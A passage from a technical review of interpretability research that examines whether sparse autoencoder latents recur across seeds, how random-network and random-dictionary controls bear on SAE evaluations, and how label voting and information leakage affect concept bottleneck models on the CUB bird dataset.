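Individual unstable latents mattered little. The team switched off a random set of either N stable latents or 4N unstable ones, then measured how well the SAE reconstructed activations and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from those reconstructions. Removing the unstable latents harmed both much less. Rarity alone doesn't explain this. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger unstable set fired more often in total.

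Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar phrases. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

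### Two sets of axes for one plane

A latent can fail to reappear even when the new SAE represents the same information. Suppose part of an activation varies evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE describes it with three latents, at most two of which are active at once. One seed places their directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another places them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

The first SAE reconstructs the point at 60 degrees by activating its latents at 0 and 120 degrees, each with strength 1, because

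(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87).

The second SAE needs only its latent at 60 degrees to reconstruct the point at 60 degrees. For the point at 0 degrees, the first SAE needs one latent and the second needs two. Both reconstruct the whole circle perfectly, and by symmetry their average total strengths are equal, so training doesn't favor either. This is basis ambiguity, in which the data determine the plane but not the axes.

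Every latent in one SAE is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so under the matching rule the SAEs share no latents. But the two sets of latents span the same plane, so comparing the planes would show perfect agreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-2. The effective rank of a group of directions, roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread, was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and 620 for equally large sets of stable ones, out of 768. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as their own. A classifier trained to identify unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable.

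This is good evidence that unstable latents occupy a recognisable region in every run. But that region has 450 dimensions, far more than a plane, and even a random subspace of that size would contain 59% of the squared length of an average direction. A large overlap between runs is therefore partly due to the region's size.

A single plane also can't easily produce latents that almost never reappear. If we rotate the three latents above by a random angle, each original latent has a match, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, about 76% of the time. Rare matches require ambiguity over more dimensions. In 16 dimensions, 32 latents pointing in random directions would include a match for a given direction only about 3% of the time.

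The team also built artificial activations from 80 features with generic directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane, then trained several SAEs on them. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features in it.

Yet the 20 features had definite directions, because the team had chosen them. The team recovered many of them by adding the SAE's error back to its one active unstable latent and clustering the results. This required knowing the number of features, so it isn't yet a practical method. Still, the result shows that disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that the network lacks definite units, since the SAE may have failed to find them.

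### Ambiguity, curves and unfinished training

Bhalla and colleagues suggested tiled manifolds, a special case of basis ambiguity, as a reason for disagreement between runs. The shared region in GPT-2 fits that explanation, but the latents' descriptions don't obviously suggest curves. Several unstable latents combined fragments of spelling, such as words starting with "Whit" or "Wal", which looks more like an arbitrary grouping of many small features. A more direct test would be to check whether unstable latents lie on curves already known from other work.

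Having too many latents can also make runs disagree. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data built from 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but whole dictionaries from different runs had a similarity of only 0.77, because each run recovered nearly all the true features but used its spare latents differently.

Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from stopping training too soon, when reconstruction error levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The SAE's reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

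But longer training didn't bring complete agreement. Liu found that the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the unstable share fell early in training but was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens, ten times the amount they usually trained on.

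Liu's results also suggest that larger dictionaries don't necessarily diverge. With enough training on Pythia 410M, dictionaries of very different sizes reached similar agreement, between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random value. At a fixed training length, the effect of size varies widely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

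The amount of training data also affects how many latents match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B activations with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, but only 2% of a BatchTopK SAE's latents met the strict matching rule. With 50 million, 29% did. They also proved that enough data will make two SAEs agree if training succeeds and all the best solutions contain the same features. Basis ambiguity violates the second condition, so more data can't remove the ambiguity in the plane.

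According to Song and colleagues, the dictionary is unique if no two sparse combinations of its directions produce the same activation. The three latents in the plane don't meet this condition because their directions add up to zero, so the sum of any two equals minus the third.

The evidence supports more than one cause for the differences between seeds. Overlap increases with training in every study that measured it, so short runs exaggerate the differences. The rest seems to reflect ambiguity over many dimensions, though nobody has shown how much of that ambiguity comes from the network and how much from the limits of SAEs.

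### The 0.7 threshold

Two directions that barely qualify as shared, with a cosine similarity of 0.7, are about 46 degrees apart and have about half their squared length in common. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, says they chose this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents on which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that two latents start to mean the same thing at 0.7.

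In the plane, the result can depend entirely on the threshold. With three latents and a random rotation, a threshold of 0.7 gives full agreement 76% of the time, and a threshold of 0.9 gives it 43% of the time. With four latents at right angles, the nearest counterpart is never more than 45 degrees away, so a threshold of 0.7 always gives full agreement. The result also depends on whether the sign of the cosine similarity counts. Song and colleagues ignore the sign, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does too. In the original example, the second SAE's directions are the exact opposites of the first's, so ignoring the sign would change the result from no agreement to perfect agreement.

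Tests on real SAEs are more reassuring about the pairing method than about the threshold:

- Replacing the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbours barely changed the shared fraction for Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 98%.
- When EleutherAI dropped the threshold and required only that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, more than 30% of latents in an SAE with 131,000 still counted as different.
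- Raising the threshold lowered the stable share for every design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, but didn't change which designs were most stable.
- For Ghosh and colleagues' SAE trained on 50 million activations, dropping the threshold raised the matched share from 29% to 83%.

The 83% may be inflated, because the runs probably started from the same initial weights, which would make counterparts easier to find. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index, such as 2782 in each SAE, which would be very unlikely with separate seeds. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed throughout, so shared initial weights may also partly explain why different Gemma Scope dictionaries contain similar latents.

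Descriptions of the latents give some independent support for a cutoff in this range. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The finding that many latents fail to recur is therefore fairly secure, but a figure such as 42% depends on the matching rule as much as on the SAEs.

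### Making the runs agree

One remedy is to limit where a latent's direction can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations. Because using every activation would be too expensive, they first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centroids and compute the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ,

where the rows of C are the centroids, each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ is a small correction. On DINOv2, a vision model, this raised the average matched similarity from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93. The variance explained hardly changed, at 89.3% compared with 89.5%.

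Some of this agreement may come from how the runs are set up. In the published code, C stays fixed and W starts as the identity matrix, so each latent starts at the centroid with the same index. If all the runs use the same centroids, they begin with the same dictionary. K-means can also depend on its starting points, so the seed may now matter at the clustering step instead. Recomputing the centroids with a new seed for every run would test this.

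Fel and colleagues also ran tests that don't rely on agreement. They made collages of four known objects, fed them to vision models, and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. On DINOv2, their relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy, against 81% for TopK. This is better evidence that the latents correspond to something real, although the researchers set the number of latents to the number of objects. The method may not transfer easily to language, since Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction with archetypal SAEs on text.

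Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that the encoder was responsible for the differences between seeds. A standard SAE's encoder computes all the feature strengths in a single step, and the dictionary then learns from any errors in them. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder and searches for the best strengths for each activation. Across four vision and language models, it reached an average matched similarity of 0.84, which was 18% above the average of six other designs but only 2% above the best of them. ConSDL also takes more computation to train, and they tested it only on fairly small models.

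In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions across methods and settings. The true features were always sparse sums of directions, so the result may not hold for curves. Choi and colleagues also say that consistency doesn't establish recovery.

The score can also rise without the features getting better. On the vision model CLIP, ConSDL scored 0.85 without its penalty against similar latents and 0.78 with it, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents trained without the penalty were near-duplicates. Liu found a temporary version of this problem when resetting inactive latents during training. Agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without the resets.

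Another approach is to combine several SAEs. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) average the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries and scaling down the latents' activations. They also train SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the previous ones. Both methods can improve reconstruction and stability over a single SAE with the same total number of latents. But joining dictionaries keeps the latents that appeared in only one run, along with many near-copies of those that recur.

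Gerasimov and colleagues instead filter the pool by removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 latents that reappear most often. They then briefly train the resulting SAE, which explains almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and has far fewer unstable latents. Its stability isn't independent evidence about GPT-2 beyond the original reappearance counts, because they used those counts to select its latents. Some of the selected latents also became less stable during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

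Agreement between independent runs makes it unlikely that a latent is an accident of one seed. It can't rule out influences common to all the runs, such as the architecture, the training data or the dictionary size. ConSDL, for example, had one latent for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072, but six related latents, for features such as fur, tails and puppies, in a dictionary of 12,288. Even if each dictionary were perfectly reproducible, the number of retriever latents would still depend on the size the researcher chose. A comparison with an untrained network can test another common influence, and on a randomly initialised GPT-2 very few latents were stable.

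Some conclusions can hold even if individual latents don't recur across seeds. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, found an average matched similarity of only about 0.35 between SAEs trained from different seeds, but its measure of how narrowly causal effects were concentrated stayed stable when the underlying network was retrained. A claim about what a single latent represents is more fragile, and should at least report how many other runs contain that latent.

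## Clusters and dictionaries fitted to random data and untrained networks

Apart from agreement between runs, people usually trust a set of units because it reconstructs activations well or because its members are easy to describe. Researchers have tested whether either property is good evidence about the trained model by applying the same methods to random data and to networks with random weights, and by using dictionaries of random directions.

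### K-means against SAEs on Pythia-70M

Stefan Heimersheim (who posts as stefanhex) ran the k-means test described earlier on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. With up to 16,384 centroids, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance. Good SAEs, which use many latents at once, explained 90% or more. Combining k-means with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, did about as well as basic SAEs.

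These are corrected figures. Heimersheim first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. The main error was that he had used a different definition of variance explained from the one used for the SAE scores. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean activation when computing the total variance, but this made little difference.

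Josh Engels, who had spotted the missing mean, repeated the comparison on GPT-2. K-means with 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. But the SAE uses far more information to describe each activation. Identifying one of 3,072 centroids takes 11.6 bits, while identifying 32 active latents out of 3,072 takes about 253 bits, before counting their strengths.

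Heimersheim also mentioned that random data seemed to give similar figures, 70% to 85%, but warned readers not to trust this because he hadn't checked the code. If any random data gave similar figures, we could learn nothing about Pythia from the k-means scores.

### How much centroids can explain in random data

Information theory limits what k-means can achieve on random data. Suppose the points follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with equal variance in each of d dimensions. Any description that leaves a share D of the variance unexplained needs at least (d/2) log₂(1/D) bits per point. The number of a centroid carries at most log₂ K bits, so D can't be smaller than K^(−2/d), and

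variance explained ≤ 1 − K^(−2/d).

For K = 16,384 and d = 512, the limit is 3.7%, because 14 bits spread over 512 dimensions provide only 0.027 bits per dimension. Reaching 72% would take at least 2⁴⁷⁰ centroids. Scoring k-means on the same points used to fit it can raise the figure, because each point helps determine its own centroid. But if 100,000 points are sorted into 16,384 groups at random, this effect contributes only about 16%.

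Clustering can therefore explain 70% to 85% of the variance in random data only if most of that variance lies in a few dimensions. With 16,384 centroids, it can explain 72% in at most 15 dimensions of equal variance, and 87% in at most nine. Heimersheim didn't say how variance was distributed across the dimensions of his random data, so his remark could be correct for some kinds of random data but impossible for others.

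Real activations can vary far more in some directions than in others. In the GPT-2 activations that Delisle and Tan studied, one direction accounts for 97% of the variance, and a few dozen centroids placed along it would explain nearly all of that. Engels's 87% is lower, so his activations were probably less concentrated. He may have used another layer, or left out the first token of each text, where the most extreme values often occur. The k-means score therefore depends heavily on details that have little to do with whether the activations form clusters.

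A fair control would draw Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real activations, so that the variance matches in each direction, and cluster them with the same K. Gaussian data are the hardest to compress for a given covariance, so if the real activations formed tight clumps or thin curves, k-means should explain more of their variance than of the control's. Evenly spread reference points, like those used for choosing K, are too weak a control. So are activations with each coordinate shuffled separately, because shuffling removes the correlations that concentrate the variance. Until someone runs the matched control on the same Pythia activations, the 72% to 87% of variance explained is compatible with either clumps or a smooth cloud that is long in a few directions.

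### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another control keeps the text and the SAE but replaces the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (An earlier version had the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They compared each trained model with three random versions:

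- The model's original weights from before any training.
- New random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- New random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the input, and the matching output weights.

They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the input vector with fresh noise each time a token appeared. The three random networks always receive the same vector for "papers", but in this control the vector is different every time, so it carries no information about which token appeared.

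To score the latents, the team sampled 100 from each SAE and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. In the main test, called fuzzing, the language model was given texts with some tokens marked and predicted from the description whether the latent fired on the marked tokens. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

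In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores for trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models. A second test, in which the language model picked out whole texts that activated a latent, gave similar results. Variance explained was also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often much lower for the control.

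Description scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, the team trained very small SAEs with four active latents. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their latents scored about as well.

One measure did separate the networks. For each latent, let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t in the texts that activate it most. The entropy

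H = −Σ p_t log p_t

is zero if the latent fires on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the noise control had it too. But only the trained networks had latents with both high entropy and high description scores, meaning that they fired on many different tokens in a way the description could predict.

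### Structure that comes from the text

The nine example latents that Heap and colleagues show for random networks each fire on a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". The SAE for the largest model has 262,144 latents, about five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary, so it has more than enough to give each token its own. These latents reflect real regularities in the activations, but the regularities come from the text and from each token having its own vector.

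Some of the descriptions are also poor. One latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description, though fluent, missed this very simple pattern and was about people or entities with authority over something.

Sparse structure in the input can survive random weights. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse strengths. Layers in a real network also apply nonlinear functions, which may add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed GloVe word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with sparser strengths than they used for the original vectors. The team left open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create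 it.

Several people in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* thought the result reflected the scoring more than the SAEs. One commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, because "fires on this token" is a complete and testable hypothesis. This commenter also argued that no SAE trained on a random transformer would find, for example, a latent that tracks position in the text. Another was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

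The first objection fits the entropy results well, as well as an earlier test in which Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents but could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture more from trained networks, and claim only that average description scores don't show it. Other tests do find a difference, including the seed comparison on an untrained GPT-2 and earlier work on chess-playing transformers, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the data.

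*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such results as a general statistical problem. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. Correcting for the number of statistical tests removes the apparent response. The correction doesn't help in harder cases, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

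The paper recommends choosing the random network to suit the question, for example by resetting only one block of layers or using a partly trained model. (Control tasks for probes randomise the labels rather than the network.) The choice matters because any trained parts left in the network can affect the comparison. Heap and colleagues' third version keeps the trained embeddings, which already contain learned relations between words, so if the fully trained network only ties with that version, a latent could reflect something learned in the embeddings rather than in the later layers.

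### Random dictionaries on a trained network

An SAE can also score well on a trained network without finding its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) starts by showing this on artificial activations. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The researchers gave four kinds of SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

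On real models the true features are unknown, so the team restricted what an SAE could learn and checked how far its scores fell. One version froze the dictionary's directions at random values. Another let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A third froze the encoder's reading vectors. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

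| What the SAE could learn | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Directions near random starting points | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| No directions | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| No reading vectors | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

The third column shows how accurately one latent, chosen using labelled examples, predicts a property such as a review's sentiment. Guessing would score 50%. The editing score measures whether swapping some latents' values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

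Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline does well on every measure. Their summary compares baseline scores of 0.69 for prediction and 0.73 for editing with 0.72 on both for fully trained SAEs, but the two baseline scores come from different restricted SAEs. Across all their models and layers, full training gave significantly higher variance explained in all 30 comparisons, better prediction in 21 and better editing in 20. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't establish equality.

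The baseline with directions near their starting points is also less random than it sounds. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature, about 29 times the typical value. The team calculate that such a latent has almost no chance of reaching 0.8 with any given feature, but it may not need to be that close. Training can also freely adjust the latent's reading vector, which determines which inputs activate it. This freedom could explain why descriptions of these latents predicted their firing with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE.

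Freezing the reading vectors is a harsher test, and it made the descriptions worse, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 70%. Readable latents therefore depend partly on what the SAE learns, although a random encoder also produces some.

Covariance also matters for the dictionary with frozen directions. The 57.0% in the table comes from random directions drawn to match the covariance of Gemma's activations. With directions drawn uniformly, the figure was 43.0%, so matching the covariance added 14 percentage points without identifying any features.

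The prediction and editing tests share a weakness because both search a very large dictionary for whatever works. One of the 73,728 latents may predict sentiment fairly well by luck, much as part of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to photographs. The editing test uses labels to learn which latents to swap, so it may find a useful combination in almost any large dictionary.

Both tests come from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks. Chanin audited its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised researchers to stop using two others. The rest varied more between reruns and distinguished SAEs less well than expected. A near-tie between a trained and a random dictionary may therefore be due as much to an insensitive test as to a poor dictionary.

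## Concept bottlenecks on bird photographs: yes-or-no concepts and leaked information

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people choose the units before training, so the list doesn't change with the random seed. But many of the properties people name, such as the redness of a belly, vary by degree, and the labels usually don't record the degree. Much of what researchers know about CBMs comes from one collection of bird photographs, so it matters how that collection was labeled.

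### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with yes-or-no annotations for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker who wasn't a bird expert. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the annotations too noisy to use directly. For example, some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

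They solved this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings according to the annotations, every crow received the label "black wings". They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112. Later studies generally copied both steps. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that voting improves overall performance but can make a model less fair.

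Voting erases variation within a species. If only the males have a red patch and 60% of the photographs show males, the females are labelled as having the patch too. The vote can also assign a leg colour to a bird whose legs are hidden. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The original annotators had rated their certainty on a four-point scale. Keeping only the answers with the highest rating, about 55% of the pairs, raised the agreement to just 84%, so hesitant answers can't explain most of the mismatch.

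The vote also gave every species its own fixed combination of 112 labels, so the voted labels identify the species perfectly. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original annotations of each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the test birds. Annotation errors explain some of that shortfall, but much of the apparent completeness of the concepts comes from the vote. A model can even get every concept right without detecting any of the features, by recognising the species and reproducing its labels.

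Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, collected some of the missing uncertainty. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as the possible colours of a wing. Participants each labelled two photographs by dividing their confidence among the options in each group, which produced 4,984 graded annotations. They often divided it very unevenly. Someone may hesitate between two colours while ruling out the others, and a yes-or-no label can't record that. Concept-based models handled this fine-grained uncertainty poorly, although training on uncertain labels helped with a coarser kind.

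### Training the two halves of a CBM

A CBM's concept predictor gives each concept a score, here between 0 and 1, and its final predictor turns the scores into an answer. Let L_c be the error on the concepts and L_y the error on the answer. Koh and colleagues introduced three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels, and separately fits the final predictor to the true labels. The final predictor only meets predicted concepts once training is over.
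- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then trains the final predictor on its scores.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising λL_c + L_y. A small λ gives priority to the answer.

The model can pass on soft concepts, which are the scores themselves, or hard concepts, which are either 0 or 1. A soft score of 0.7 is supposed to mean a 70% chance that the concept is present, so it could express some of the doubt that Collins and colleagues measured. But a final predictor trained on these scores can use any information they contain.

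### A score for one concept that reveals another

Leakage is information in a concept's predicted value beyond whether the concept is present. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrate it with models that use two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, to predict c₁ OR c₂. In a hard model, the scores for c₁ clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a group near 0.5 where the model was unsure. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the scores for c₁ also varied with c₂ and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, they were distributed more like the answer than like c₁.

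Some invented scores make the mechanism easier to see:

| c₁ | c₂ | Answer | Score for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Rounding these scores gives the right value of c₁ every time, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact score also reveals c₂, and the final predictor can get every answer right by checking whether the score for c₁ exceeds 0.2. Suppose a user sees the second case and corrects 0.35 to 0. The correction removes the information about c₂, so the answer changes from right to wrong.

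Parisini and colleagues define two measures of leakage. Both use mutual information, I, and entropy, H, which here measures how uncertain a quantity is. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is the extra information that its score s_i carries about the answer y, compared with its true label c_i:

CTL_i = max(0, I(s_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y)).

The interconcept leakage of a pair is the extra information that their scores carry about each other:

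ICL_ij = max(0, I(s_i; s_j)/√(H(s_i)H(s_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

A model's overall leakage scores are averages over its concepts and over its pairs of concepts. In the invented example, suppose that c₁ and c₂ are independent and that each is present half the time. Knowing the true c₁ then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing the score for c₁ removes all of it, so CTL₁ is 0.62. If the score for c₂ is always exactly 0 or 1, the interconcept leakage of the pair is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

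A model can leak information and still have perfect accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true labels, the λ = 0.1 model still got every answer right, but the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy fell to about 33%. Across the models they trained on CUB, the correlation between leakage and this kind of drop in accuracy was 0.72 for CTL and 0.67 for ICL, compared with 0.44 for an older measure.

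Joint training encourages leakage, but scores can leak information without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither, so the true labels were always "no". They then froze the predictor and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right 69% of the time, compared with an expected 50%. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it also reflects roughly where the image lies among all the others. That position helped the second network because an image's position along the direction of greatest variation was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

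Rounding the scores to yes or no can therefore be useful, because it can remove information that the designer never meant to let through. But it also removes information about how uncertain the model was that each concept was present.

### Hard and soft models on CUB

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez compared hard and soft models on CUB in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Their concept accuracy counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

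| Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never got all the concepts right but still named the right species 82.1% of the time, so its scores must have carried information about the species in some other form.

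The hard model's lead over the soft independent model is harder to interpret. Both train the concept predictor on the same objective, so hard concepts can't explain the 20-point difference in concept accuracy. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, and gave the hard model a more flexible final predictor. On their other dataset, of hospital records, they trained every model in this comparison for 20 passes, and the hard and soft independent models had the same concept accuracy.

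The autoregressive model predicts each concept from the photograph and the concepts it has already predicted, so it can learn which concepts occur together. Havasi and colleagues present its results as a success for hard concepts. But it gets all 112 concepts right almost exactly as often as it gets the species right, as we would expect from a model that recognises the species and reproduces that species' voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues make a similar point about high concept accuracy in general. A predictor that followed the evidence in each photograph would match the voted labels on only about 82% of pairs, so a model that does much better must be inferring some concepts from the species.

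The models differed more clearly under intervention, when Havasi and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels, one group at a time. The hard models and the soft independent model improved, while the sequential and joint models quickly got worse. Since the soft independent model passes on graded scores, training the final predictor on true labels seems to protect a model here more than making the concepts hard does.

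Saralajew and colleagues looked in the image for the source of the extra information. They trained a new classifier to predict the species from a model's concept scores. It reached 72% accuracy when the concept predictor could use the whole photograph, but only 43% when each score depended on a small patch, not far above the 37.5% that the original annotations support. Most of the extra information therefore came from features spread across the image, and joint training restored some of it.

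### Whether hard concepts can leak

Parisini and colleagues say that hard models, by definition, can't leak. Their hard models are trained independently, so the concept predictor never learns the task, and the final predictor receives only zeros and ones. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues as showing that hard concepts also leak, only more weakly. The two claims are mostly about different things.

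Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts, each defined by which side of a random flat boundary an image falls on. Even a modest number of these yes-or-no answers captured more about the distribution of handwritten digits than one might expect. This is plausible because eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own. All the answers could be correct, however much they reveal together. They would then have no leakage by Parisini and colleagues' measure, which compares each predicted value with its own true label.

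Their phrase "by definition" is still too strong, because a hard predictor can make errors that depend on the species. Suppose two equally common species each have a red belly in half of their photographs, so that belly colour gives no information about the species. The predictor is always right about the first species but misses half of the red bellies in the second, perhaps because that species is usually photographed in shade. It therefore predicts "red" for 50% of one species and 25% of the other, giving a small but nonzero CTL of about 0.05. An independently trained final predictor can't learn to exploit this pattern, because its training data doesn't include the errors, but a sequentially trained one could.

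In practice, hard concepts seem to block most of the leakage that these measures detect. CTL and ICL didn't differ significantly from zero in any of the hard models that Parisini and colleagues tested. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that when concepts were chosen to be irrelevant to the task, soft scores still gave high accuracy, but switching to hard scores reduced it to about 50%.

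The measures also depend on which labels are treated as true. On CUB, the species determines every voted label, so I(c_i; y) equals H(c_i), its maximum, and a yes-or-no prediction can't exceed it by much. If the original annotations were the standard, the label would carry less information about the species, and the same prediction could count as leaking. A CTL near zero on CUB therefore doesn't rule out that the model inferred the concept from the species.

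### A case for letting some information through

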